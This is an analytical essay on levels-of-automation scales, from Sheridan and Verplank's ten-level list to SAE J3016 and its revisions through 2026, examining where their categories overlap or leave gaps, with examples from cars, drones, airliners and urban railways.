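# Levels of automation: why the categories overlap, why revisions open new gaps, and whether autonomy can be classified

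## What levels of automation are and what they are for

A level of automation is a numbered category for how a person and a machine divide a task. Scales of automation range from fully manual work to machines that need no human involvement. Engineers have written them for undersea robots, aircraft, weapons and cars, and more recently for AI agents. The best known is the car industry's standard, SAE J3016, which has six levels, 0 to 5.

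Some machines are hard to place on the scale. In a prototype robotaxi on a public road, the software does all the steering, braking and watching for other traffic, while an employee behind the wheel watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. The company intends the finished car to run with no driver. What happens inside the prototype looks like Level 2, where the machine steers and controls speed while a person supervises, but the software is meant for Level 4, where nobody has to supervise. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explicitly classifies such a car as Level 4, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the production feature to do, whether or not a test driver is present. Two cars can therefore have different levels while the people and software in them do exactly the same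 jobs, and a bystander cannot tell which car has which level.

### Automation and autonomy

In everyday talk about cars and drones, "automated" and "autonomous" mean much the same thing. Engineers try to distinguish them, with mixed success. Automation is the simpler idea. SAE International, following the Oxford English Dictionary, defines it as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labour, so even a washing machine counts as automation.

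In *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 volume for NATO policymakers, Williams and Scharre distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones. An automatic system follows fixed rules from a limited set of inputs to a limited set of outputs, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system decides what to do based on what it detects around it, and the same inputs may not always produce the same output. In a footnote, Williams and Scharre consider the objection that an autonomous system might just be a very complicated automatic one. They reply that a truly self-governing system has to learn and adapt, which leaves its overall behaviour predictable but not its individual actions. They nevertheless call the distinction "almost irrelevant" to how much control people ought to have, because answering that question requires knowing how much control people actually have, whatever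 goes on inside the machine.

The volume also criticises the word "system" in the phrase "autonomous system". In defence, a system normally includes the aircraft, the radio links, the ground station and the crew. A Predator drone has no pilot aboard, but a large crew on the ground flies and supports it, so the system as a whole is manned. No military system is fully autonomous in that sense. People use "level of autonomy" to describe control passing from the staffed ground station to the aircraft, which are both parts of the same system. The volume therefore recommends the phrase "system with autonomous functions", where a function is one part of a task, such as navigation or choosing a target.

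SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". Roboticists once used it for machines with both the ability and the authority to make their own decisions, but it now often means little more than "automated". It also obscures whether a car depends on outside information, in which case "cooperative" would be more accurate. In law, autonomy means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system obeys its user's commands. The word combines two ideas, self-sufficiency (managing without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A car that can drive anywhere unaided but goes only where its passenger sends it is highly self-sufficient but barely self-directed.

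### Three scales, made for three purposes

In 1951, before there were levels of automation, the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". He credited people with improvising, inductive reasoning and judgement, and machines with quick responses, smooth and precise force, and deductive reasoning. With such a list, a designer can go through a job function by function and assign each one to whichever side does it better. Machines have since overtaken people on several of Fitts's points, and there is no agreed replacement for his list.

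Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had a problem that did not divide so neatly. They were reviewing the remote control of undersea vehicles, whose cameras and mechanical arms extend the reach of an operator somewhere else. No robot of the day could do unfamiliar underwater work alone. A computer could, however, take over a routine stretch of it, such as unscrewing a nut, while the operator watched and stood ready to step in. Between working the arm by hand and leaving everything to the computer lay a good many arrangements, and the two researchers put ten of them in a list. In shorter words than theirs:

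1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it.
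7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program finds that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The lower levels differ mostly in who finds and picks the options, and those around the middle differ in whether the person can still prevent the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the computer reports to the person. At level 10, the computer also decides whether to act.

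O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the online edition of a textbook by Sheridan, explains that the levels were a response to the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Critics later complained that the list gave designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan replies that it was meant only to lay out the possibilities. He was still using it this way decades later. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for people who work in aviation, offers a nine-level version and applies it to an old argument about whether pilots and controllers should stay "in the loop". Sheridan writes that the question is which level to use, rather than yes or no. He notes that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 of the newer list were by then reaching air traffic controllers.

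Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed how to choose a level of automation in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level, from low to high, and the scale for the deciding stage is a version of the ten-step list. A system therefore has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. Sheridan discusses an air traffic control arrangement in which software watches the traffic, spots aircraft that may be heading for a collision and alerts the controller, who has to work out a remedy and pass it on to the pilots. This system's profile is high on acquiring and analysing information and low on deciding and acting, so a single number in between would describe none of the four stages correctly.

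To use the model, a designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and asks how those levels would affect the person's workload and grasp of the situation, whether the person would tend to trust the machine too much, and which skills they would lose from lack of practice. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. If the answers are bad, the designer changes the levels and repeats the evaluation.

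SAE J3016 is meant for a wider audience. SAE International first issued it in January 2014, largely adopting an earlier set of levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a sixth for full automation. Its stated purposes are to clarify the driver's role, if any, to help lawmakers and standards bodies decide what their rules cover, to give engineers a framework for specifications, and to give everyone a stable shorthand.

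The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not include deciding where and when to travel.

*Fallback* is the response when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. A person performing the fallback may keep driving manually or bring the car to a safe stop, while an automated system brings it to a safe stop.

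That set of conditions is the *operational design domain* (ODD). It can be as narrow as one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

With these terms the six levels fit in a small table.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Limited |
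| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The levels in the table apply to features rather than whole cars, and one car can have features at several levels: cruise control that keeps its distance (Level 1), a traffic-jam feature (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4), each used at a different point in a trip. The entries also describe the roles that the design assigns, whether or not anyone performs them. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as the person responsible for fallback. This is why SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its knowledge of the design.

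### What a scale of levels has to get right

A classification should place every case in exactly one category. A scale of automation levels has an overlap if one system, correctly described, fits two levels, and a gap if a real or possible system fits none. Because the levels are numbered, their order must also mean something.

SAE International says that a feature cannot logically belong to more than one level. For example, a feature that does all the driving in dense motorway traffic is Level 3 if it ever relies on the driver to bring the car to a safe stop, and a higher level if it can always do so itself. If a yes-or-no question like this separates each level from the next, and the answers are available, the levels cannot overlap in principle. Sheridan and Verplank's list instead describes each level, and the reader has to judge which description fits best.

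The second test depends on what a scale is supposed to cover. J3016 is meant to cover the full range of driving automation features that do some of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it falls outside the scope. A limit on scope need not be a fault, since no classification covers everything, but excluding a case can also be a convenient way to hide a gap.

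Numbers can be used to label things, rank them or show how far apart they are. When three runners finish a race, the numbers on their shirts only tell them apart, which makes a nominal scale. Their places (first, second, third) put them in order without showing how far apart they were, which makes an ordinal scale. The clock times at which they finished, say 10:02, 10:03 and 10:09, form an interval scale, on which the gaps can also be compared. Here the second gap is six times the first.

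Nothing in the ten-level list shows that the levels are evenly spaced. The step from listing options to suggesting one has no known size, and neither does the step from always reporting to reporting on request. Levels 2 and 8 average to 5, where the computer acts once the person approves, but there is no reason to consider that halfway between them. The list is at best ordinal, and even then someone has to specify what increases with the level.

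SAE International claims less than this for its own levels, calling them "nominal, rather than ordinal" and ruling out fractions such as 2.5. A higher number does not imply that a feature is better, more sophisticated or going to reach the market later. The standard gives the example of airport shuttles on closed tracks, which have been Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. But the word "nominal" probably goes too far. Up to Level 4, each step gives the machine another part of the work: one kind of motion control, then both, then watching the road and responding, then the fallback. Level 5 adds no new work but removes the limits on operating conditions. The levels therefore have an order, which would be lost if SAE shuffled the numbers.

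Existing scales have overlaps and gaps, and people who have studied them disagree about what that means. Some think the categories are immature and that more careful definitions will fix the problems. Others think levels are the wrong model of how people and machines work together, so refining them is wasted effort. A more radical view is that autonomy is not a technical property, so there is nothing in the machine itself for a scale to classify. Still others regard levels as conventions that should be judged by how well they serve the engineers, drivers and courts that use them.

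## How levels overlap and what they leave out

A route planner that shows every way to the airport and highlights the one it recommends fits two levels of Sheridan and Verplank's list. It works out the options (Level 2) and suggests one (Level 3). The overlap is clearer in Sheridan's 1992 wording, which the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2017) reproduces in his lecture slides. There the computer offers "a complete set of action alternatives" at Level 2, narrows them down to a few at Level 3 and suggests one at Level 4, so the planner fits Levels 2 and 4 but not Level 3.

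Assigning each system the highest level that fits would remove the overlap, but it would also hide a difference that matters to drivers. The planner would become Level 4, the same as a planner that announces a single route and shows no others, even though only the first lets drivers compare routes.

Taking the higher number when two levels apply causes more serious problems higher up the list. Office computers often warn that they will restart in ten minutes unless the user cancels, then show a note afterwards saying that they restarted. The chance to cancel is Level 6 and the note is Level 7. Classifying this computer as Level 7 groups it with one that restarts without warning and reports it later. The classification then omits the user's veto, which is arguably the most important fact about the arrangement.

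A computer might instead announce the restart and go ahead whatever the user does. Neither Level 6 nor Level 7 describes this computer, because Level 6 gives the user a chance to stop the restart and at Level 7 the user learns of it only afterwards. Inagaki (2018) writes in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation") that he and his colleagues identified the missing level, which they numbered 6.5, in 1998 and that it matters in both theory and practice.

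Automatic emergency braking fits the list even less well. Suppose a driver is pressing the accelerator when the car detects a stopped lorry ahead and brakes hard. The car has offered no options, asked for no approval and allowed no time for a veto, which rules out Levels 2 to 6. Levels 7 to 9 don't fit because the computer does the whole job at those levels, and here the driver does nearly all of it. Nor does Level 10, where the computer decides everything, because this system controls only the braking for a second or two. Level 7 fits fairly well if the job is defined as "braking for this lorry" and a dashboard light reports the intervention, but that definition omits the fact that the driver was already controlling the car and wanted to do something else. The list describes ways to divide a job before anyone starts it, and it has no level for a machine that overrules someone partway through.

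Most of these faults arise because the list combines several questions into one scale: who chooses the action, what permission the machine needs and what the person hears afterwards. An answer to one question does not settle the others. The machine may need approval, be subject to a veto, or face neither restriction, and it may report always, on request, or at its own discretion. That makes nine combinations of permission and reporting, and the list has five levels for them. Levels overlap when the answers to two questions put a system at different levels, and a gap appears when no level matches one of the answers.

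### One aircraft at three levels

Larger jobs are also hard to classify because their parts can be automated to different levels. On a reconnaissance drone, for example, the crew might plan the mission by hand, which is Level 1. The software then flies the route and reports its progress only if someone asks, which is Level 8. When the cameras pick out a possible target, the software proposes it and designates it only if an operator approves, which is Level 5.

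Each function fits a level well enough, but problems arise when someone writing a contract or a rule needs one number for the whole aircraft. Readers would take the highest, 8, to mean that the software designates targets and reports this only on request, and the lowest, 1, to mean that a pilot flies the aircraft by hand. The average, about 4.7, is meaningless because the steps between levels have no known size.

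The levels also change during the flight. If the drone loses its radio link and turns for home by itself, nobody can stop it or ask for a report, so navigation moves towards Level 10. Target designation stops because nobody can approve it. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that a system can be "in more than one discrete level simultaneously" and gives this as one reason to abandon levels. A milder remedy would be to list the drone's three levels separately in a profile.

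### Twenty-four combinations for six levels

J3016 should do better, because SAE International bases its levels on questions about who does what. The questions are whether the system controls neither steering nor speed, one of them, or both; whether the driver or the system watches the road and responds; whether the user or the system performs the fallback; and whether the operating conditions are limited or unlimited. The answers can be combined in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways, and the six levels use six of them, if Level 0 counts as having unlimited conditions.

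| Steering and speed by the system | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As defined for each level | As defined | As defined | As defined | 6 | Levels 0 to 5 |
| Neither or one | System | Either | Either | 8 | Impossible as sustained driving |
| Neither | Driver | User | Limited | 1 | Meaningless |
| Neither | Driver | System | Either | 2 | Meaningless |
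| One or both | Driver | User | Unlimited | 2 | Possible |
| One or both | Driver | System | Either | 4 | Possible, and partly on the road |
| Both | System | User | Unlimited | 1 | Possible |

Eight of the combinations are impossible because responding fully to events on the road requires control of both steering and speed. A system that controls only speed can brake for a cyclist but cannot go around one, so the driver has to steer. Three more are meaningless because a car without driving automation has no system that could fail or leave its intended conditions.

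Engineers could build the remaining seven, but no level describes them exactly. SAE International defines Levels 1 and 2 as specific to an operational design domain, so a lane-centring system meant for every road in all weathers fits neither definition. A car that drives itself everywhere but needs a person to take over when a sensor fails also has no exact level, because Level 3 covers only limited conditions and Level 5 requires automated fallback.

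SAE International softens this when it introduces the standard's summary table, writing that the entries are minimum capabilities, so a feature can exceed its level in one respect. All seven combinations then get a level of 1, 2 or 3. But a Level 5 feature also meets every minimum for Level 4, so the principle works only if each feature is assigned the highest level that fits. As with the route planner, the drawback is that different machines get the same level.

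### Cars that stop themselves

The four combinations in which a driver supervises and the system provides the fallback matter most in practice. Some cars steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road, and brake to a full stop if the driver no longer responds to prompts, which makes the car the driver's fallback in the ordinary sense of the word.

Some cars that need supervision stop themselves when the driver is no longer supervising. Under J3016 this stop is not fallback, because fallback covers only system failures and departures from the operational design domain, and here the system is working properly and the driver has failed. A note in the standard mentions such cars and compares the stop to a "failure mitigation strategy", but the standard uses that term only for systems that need no supervision. The car is therefore Level 2, like a car whose system sounds an alarm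 and switches itself off.

At Level 3, if the user ignores a request to take over, the car may come to a controlled halt in its lane. SAE International calls this failure mitigation and leaves it outside the taxonomy because it is a function of the vehicle rather than of the driving system. At Level 4, the driving system is responsible for the stop, but the car may still halt in its lane, depending on the circumstances. A bystander could see cars at three different levels perform the same manoeuvre.

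The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 then depends partly on which component is credited with stopping the vehicle. SAE International concedes that the driving system may share processors and code with other systems in the vehicle. Two makers could install the same stopping routine, one counting it as part of the driving system and the other as a separate safeguard. Even if the machines were identical, the instructions would still differ in a way that matters to the person, because a Level 4 passenger may sleep while a Level 3 user has to stay ready.

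This case also arises in regulation. *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage*, an article on the motoring website The Autopian, quotes a UN rule that Mercedes-Benz had cited to its writer. Under the rule, if the driver fails to take over, the system must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing the car within its lane and aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. J3016 assigns the equivalent stop to the vehicle rather than the system. The article also quotes a description of German law under which a Level 4 car, unlike a Level 3 one, must be able to reach a safer place such as the hard shoulder. J3016 has no such requirement, so a car that can always stop safely, but only in its lane, could be Level 4 under J3016 but not under German law as described.

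Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) analyzed this boundary mathematically in *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*. They derived the best design for the request to intervene, the alert that tells the user of a Level 3 car to take over, and proved that a Level 3 car with this design no longer fits the description "conditional driving automation". In his lecture slides, Inagaki (2018) adds that such a car is not Level 4 either. Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the definition of Level 3 is incomplete and that the list lacks at least one important level.

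Level 3 covers a wide range of features. SAE International classifies a feature as Level 3 if it can stop the car safely on a road with a clear hard shoulder but not on a road without one. The level therefore includes both features that reach a safe stop 99 times in 100 and features that never do. Level 4 has an exception for "rare" and "catastrophic" failures that disable the driving system, but the standard gives no figure for how rare they must be.

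The amount of notice a Level 3 car must give is similarly open-ended. The Autopian asks how long an inattentive person should have to notice the request, understand the traffic and take over. J3016 specifies "at least several seconds" and otherwise "sufficient time". A user given three seconds would need to pay almost as much attention as at Level 2, while one given five minutes would be nearly as free as a Level 4 passenger.

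### Where the other boundaries give way

The standard assigns watching the road to either the driver or the system, but often both do it. A Level 2 system detects and responds to some events, and the driver has to "complete" the task. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, call this leftover allocation, because engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the person. They worry mainly about safety, since people are poor at watching a machine for long periods. Leftover allocation also makes classification harder, because what is left to the driver differs from car to car. One Level 2 car may miss most cyclists while another misses only unusual debris, so their drivers have quite different jobs.

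The same thing happens at Level 4. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Recognising and classifying objects is part of the dynamic driving task, yet the feature stays at Level 4 because the worker only advises and the car still does the driving in real time. This distinction is defensible, but it lets a person do part of the watching at a level whose table entry is "system".

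Levels 1 and 2 can also overlap when a driver combines features. Suppose a car has cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and a separate lane-centring feature. Each is Level 1 when considered separately, but if the driver switches on both, the car controls steering and speed together while the driver supervises, which is how J3016 describes Level 2.

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their operating conditions. SAE International acknowledges that these conditions are independent of who does the driving, and that the taxonomy combines the two in one scale "for simplicity". A full description of most features therefore needs both a level and an operational design domain. Specialists sometimes leave out the domain. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, describe a Level 4 car as able to drive unsupervised "under all conditions", which is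 roughly the definition of Level 5.

The reason a car's operation is limited can also affect its level. According to SAE International, a car able to drive on every US road can still be Level 5 if legal or business reasons keep it from crossing into Canada or Mexico. But a footnote in the same standard allows business considerations to shape an operational design domain, and a feature with a limited domain cannot be Level 5. So a business restriction counts against Level 5 only if the maker treats it as part of the domain.

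Automatic emergency braking has no level of its own here either. It resembles one of the "impossible" combinations, since the car briefly monitors the road and responds while the person drives. SAE International excludes it, along with electronic stability control and lane keeping that only steers a drifting car back, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. This is consistent for a taxonomy of roles, but it means that a car with every such safeguard is Level 0 when the person drives, the same as a car with none.

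The exclusion depends on the word "sustained", which J3016 uses in an unusual sense. Ordinary cruise control can hold a speed for hours, but SAE International does not count it as sustained because it does not react to other traffic, so it is Level 0. In a driverless car, however, emergency braking counts as part of the driving system. The standard refers readers to a separate framework for a wider range of features, which it groups into warnings, sustained automation and momentary interventions.

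### Who decides the level

J3016 can call its levels mutually exclusive despite these cases because a feature's level depends on the maker's design intent, as it did for the prototype robotaxi. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. In one of SAE International's examples, a feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even when it encounters a road it cannot handle.

This rule makes sense because testing alone cannot determine a level, and drivers could not rely on a level that changed with every malfunction to know, before setting off, whether they have to watch the road.

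But when a car fits two descriptions, the rule has the maker declare which one applies, even though the car still fits both. Canellas and Haga object that this gives drivers more vehicle states to keep track of and makes those states less certain. They also point out that in 2020 Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. A company unsure whether its feature was Level 2 or Level 3 therefore had a practical reason to choose Level 2.

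### Why the faults gather in the middle

The ends of a scale are easier to define than the middle because either the person or the machine performs every function. Suppose a job has ten functions, each done by one or the other. There is one way to give them all to the person and one way to give them all to the machine, but there are 1,022 ways to divide them, and 252 of those give the machine exactly five. Many of these divisions would be unworkable, as some of J3016's combinations are, but a scale with a handful of middle levels still has to group very different systems together. All seven of J3016's unused but possible combinations lie between Level 0 and Level 5, and so do the cars that the industry unofficially calls "Level 2+".

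The lowest and highest levels are not absolute. Level 0 includes cars that brake by themselves in an emergency, and a Level 5 car may have a border it cannot cross. Still, in surveys reported in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, consumers were best at telling the extremes apart, both with the J3016 levels and with a set written for the public.

The carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2022) wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially over the driver's responsibility. Faulty definitions probably explain only part of that confusion. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is one of the clearest in the standard, since the driver has to supervise at Level 2 but not at Level 3. But the two can seem alike to the driver, because both cars steer, brake and accelerate by themselves,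 and both may signal the driver to take over.

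## What happened when the scales were revised

J3016 has been revised four times since 2014 and still has the same six levels, but the text around them has grown. The 2016 edition has 30 pages and 25 numbered definitions, the 2021 edition has 41 pages and 32 definitions, and the edition SAE International issued in September 2026 has 52 pages. Many of the additions deal with systems that the earlier wording classified badly or not at all.

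### Scope and conditions, 2014 to 2018

The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems* (2014), listed levels from no automation to full automation but defined only the top three in detail. Nearly every car on sale at the time belonged to a lower level. In 2016 SAE International fully defined the lower levels, keeping the original names and numbers. Level 1 now meant that the system controls steering or speed "but not both simultaneously". That wording separates Level 1 from Level 2 when a driver uses a single feature, but not when a driver switches on two Level 1 features together.

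In the 2016 edition, SAE International also restricted the levels to "sustained" automation, which excludes emergency braking, stability control and lane-keeping assistance.

Specialists still use the term "lane-keeping assistance" inconsistently. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers, carmakers and policymakers use the levels, gives it as an example of Level 1 and describes it as keeping the car centred in its lane. J3016 also puts that feature at Level 1 but calls it lane centring, and uses "lane-keeping assistance" for a feature it excludes from the levels. A buyer reading a brochure faces the same ambiguity.

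By 2021, SAE International was referring readers to a separate framework that covers the excluded features. The exclusion kept these features from causing trouble in the levels, but they overlap again in the other framework, where one feature can belong to more than one group, as when an emergency braking system also sounds an alarm.

A change of vocabulary in 2016 was more successful. The first edition had described a system's limits by "driving mode", a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. A shuttle that runs only on one military base and only in daylight has limits of place and time, which are not types of driving. SAE International therefore adopted the operational design domain, which can include limits of any kind. It also defined a "usage specification", a two-part profile that combines a level with a domain, such as Level 4 in designated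 urban centres. This distinguishes an airport shuttle on a closed track from a robotaxi in city traffic, although both are Level 4, and its introduction did not change any feature's level.

The new term did not settle where Level 4 ends and Level 5 begins. The 2016 edition required a Level 5 car to handle all road conditions that a driver could manage. The 2021 edition limits this requirement to the car's "region of the world" but does not define a region. Kim and colleagues note that experts may still dispute the boundary, since "unconditional" in the definition does not mean anywhere on earth.

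The 2018 revision was smaller. SAE International added terms, corrected a few errors and expanded the explanatory notes to deal with "frequently misunderstood concepts". It gave the same reason, in the same words, for the 2021 edition, so the 2018 notes had evidently not ended the misunderstandings.

### The line between Levels 3 and 4

In the 2016 edition of SAE International's scale, cars at both Level 3 and Level 4 could issue a "request to intervene". A Level 3 car depended on the user to respond, whereas a Level 4 car would bring itself to a safe stop if nobody did. In 2021 SAE reserved the term for Level 3. A Level 4 car may still alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is about to end, but that person needs to drive only if they want to finish the trip.

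This change removed an ambiguity from the definitions, but in the car both alerts may still be the same chime. A driver who hears it must already know the feature's level to know whether ignoring it is safe.

The 2016 edition required a Level 3 system to give enough notice for "a typical person" to respond. The 2021 edition requires enough notice for the fallback-ready user, who may be in the car or elsewhere and must be "properly qualified". The new wording suits a trained operator at a remote desk, but it removes the "typical person", who was the standard's only benchmark for how much notice is enough.

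The 2021 edition also left one kind of automatic stop without a term. In 2016 SAE International gave the example of a Level 2 parking feature that a user starts from outside the car. If the feature fails, the car stops by itself, which SAE classed as reaching a "minimal risk condition", its term for the safe state that fallback aims at. The 2021 edition omits the example and makes reaching that condition the driver's task at Levels 1 and 2, so the term no longer covers the parking feature's stop. "Failure mitigation strategy" doesn't cover it either, because the 2021 edition reserves that term for features that need no supervision.

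### Helpers outside the car

Companies that run driverless cars employ people to help remotely when a car gets stuck. The 2016 edition of J3016 had a term for someone who drives a car remotely but none for someone who only advises it. In an interview published as *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), the chair of the J3016 committee called the new terms for remote support one of the more important changes that year.

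*Remote driving* means performing some or all of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback, in real time from outside the driver's seat. *Remote assistance* means giving a driverless car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Unlike a remote driver, a remote assistant cannot overrule the system's steering and braking, and the system does all the driving even while it receives help.

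The distinction classifies most cases well, but SAE International's example of assistance is borderline. A Level 4 car meets unexpected roadworks and cannot get past, so a person elsewhere draws a new path around them and the car follows it. Planning manoeuvres is part of the dynamic driving task, and drawing a path around an obstacle looks much like planning a manoeuvre.

The definition also sets no limit on how often a car may request advice. The roadworks in the example are inside the car's operational design domain, where a Level 4 system is supposed to do all the driving. A car that stopped safely and called for advice every kilometre would still be Level 4. Working out how much human work a robotaxi service needs therefore requires knowing how many calls its cars make.

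The same revision filled a gap that earlier editions had created. Since 2016 the standard had allowed the user who provides fallback at Level 3 to be outside the car, but it restricted vehicles designed to run without a driver to Levels 4 and 5. A driverless delivery van that relied on a remote person to take over after a failure therefore did not properly fit any level. In 2021 SAE International allowed such vehicles at Level 3, provided that the remote user can notice both requests from the system and evident faults in the vehicle. This condition is demanding because a remote user needs sensors to detect faults that someone in the driver's seat would feel, such as a burst tyre pulling the car sideways.

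If the van carried people instead of parcels, a rider in the back would have no part in operating it and would therefore fit the standard's definition of a passenger. But the standard's table of user roles lists passengers only at Levels 4 and 5. At Level 3, the only role for someone inside the vehicle is the fallback-ready user, who by definition sits in the driver's seat. The revision closed a gap in the levels by admitting the driverless Level 3 vehicle, but it left people riding in one with no role in the table.

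*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began as a common technical vocabulary and later expanded to cover the roles of people. The 2016 version had four user categories (driver, passenger, fallback-ready user and dispatcher), and the 2021 version added the remote assistant.

### The 2026 edition

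The September 2026 edition has new short descriptions of the levels. Level 2 used to appear in the opening list as "partial driving automation", which does not tell drivers what they have to do. SAE International now describes it as driver support for steering and speed that needs continual supervision. Level 3 is automated driving under defined conditions, and a person is needed after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

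The last phrase restates the 2021 distinction between alerts in plain language. A person may have to drive a Level 4 car to reach the destination, but safety does not depend on that person driving. The new descriptions address the complaint that the old names hid the driver's job. But SAE International warns that the descriptions are not the definitions, so classifying a borderline feature still requires the longer text. Emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance remain outside the scale.

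SAE International also published the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under the number 22736. The two organizations began work on a successor in August 2023, planned as a full technical specification. Catalogues list the 2021 joint edition as current and under review, so the American standard appears to have moved ahead of the international version.

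### Level 2+

Engineers and marketers have meanwhile added unofficial levels that the committee never adopted. Level 2 includes a car that keeps its lane on a motorway while the driver holds the wheel. It also includes a car that changes lanes by itself, handles city junctions and lets the driver let go of the wheel, as long as the driver still has to supervise. Makers of the more capable systems wanted to distinguish them without promising Level 3. The chip company Nvidia announced a "Level 2+" system in January 2019, and some carmakers have since used "Level 2++".

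Labels such as Level 2+ fill a real need, because a buyer choosing between two Level 2 cars cannot tell from the number which one can do more. But these labels describe capability, while J3016 classifies roles. The plus sign suggests that the driver has less to do, even though the driver's role is the same in both cars. No standard defines where Level 2+ starts, so one company's Level 2+ may be another's ordinary Level 2.

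The risk of misunderstanding is considerable. Before the first Level 3 car entered the European market, 92 per cent of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, according to a 2021 publication by Harms and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues. The same publication reports that drivers feel less responsible for safe driving when a system's name contains "auto" or "automatic" rather than "assist". Kim and colleagues add that users may find a hands-off Level 2 system especially hard to distinguish from Level 3.

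Regulators have mostly restricted what carmakers can call their systems and left the levels unchanged. In April 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do. Reuters reported that the ministry had barred terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the country's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, covers Levels 3 and 4. The standard gives no intermediate status to systems sold as Level 2+.

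California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla for calling its Level 2 system "Autopilot". A judge found the name misleading in December 2025. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in marketing in the state and would keep its licence to sell cars. The dispute was about what customers would take the name to mean, not about the system's level.

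European countries mostly apply United Nations vehicle rules, which don't use level numbers. The rules' term for supervised systems is "driver control assistance systems", and Kim and colleagues describe moves to include versions that allow hands-off driving and start lane changes themselves. The category can therefore expand to cover more capable systems, while its name still implies that the driver is in control.

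Others have tried merging levels. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute proposed three modes for the public: assisted, automated and autonomous. In the automated mode the driver must take over on request, which separates Level 3 from Level 4. The European research project MEDIATOR instead combined Levels 3 and 4. This leaves fewer boundaries to confuse people, but it removes the boundary that determines whether the person in the driver's seat may sleep.

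### Aircraft, trains and ships

In 2013, a working group of regulators and industry convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a study of how crews use automation. It reports that several airlines had written rigid levels of flight-deck automation into their policies and trained their pilots to use them, but gave up the levels after finding in practice that the equipment could not be ranked in a single order.

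An airliner has an autopilot, which moves the flight controls, an autothrottle, which sets engine power, and a flight management system, which works out the route and target heights and speeds. Pilots can combine these in many ways, and some combinations are not plainly more or less automated than others. For example, one pilot may fly by hand along a route from the flight management system while the autothrottle controls the speed. Another may let the autopilot hold a heading the crew has selected and move the throttles by hand.

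If each of the three devices is either on or off, there are eight combinations. A scale that starts with all three off and switches on one more at each level covers only four of them, whatever order the airline chooses. Real equipment has more modes, so the problem is worse in practice. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. They lost a simple shorthand for training, but pilots no longer had to translate a sensible choice into a level.

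The international standard for automated urban railways has grades of automation from 0 to 4. At Grade 2, the train starts, runs and stops automatically between stations while a driver in the front cab watches the track. At Grade 3, there is no driver, but an attendant travels somewhere on the train. Japanese railways wanted a grade in between for lines with level crossings, where there may be obstacles on the track. In this arrangement, which Japan's transport ministry calls Grade 2.5, an attendant without a driver's licence sits in the front cab and can make an emergency stop. The railway company JR Kyushu introduced it on its Kashii Line in March 2024.

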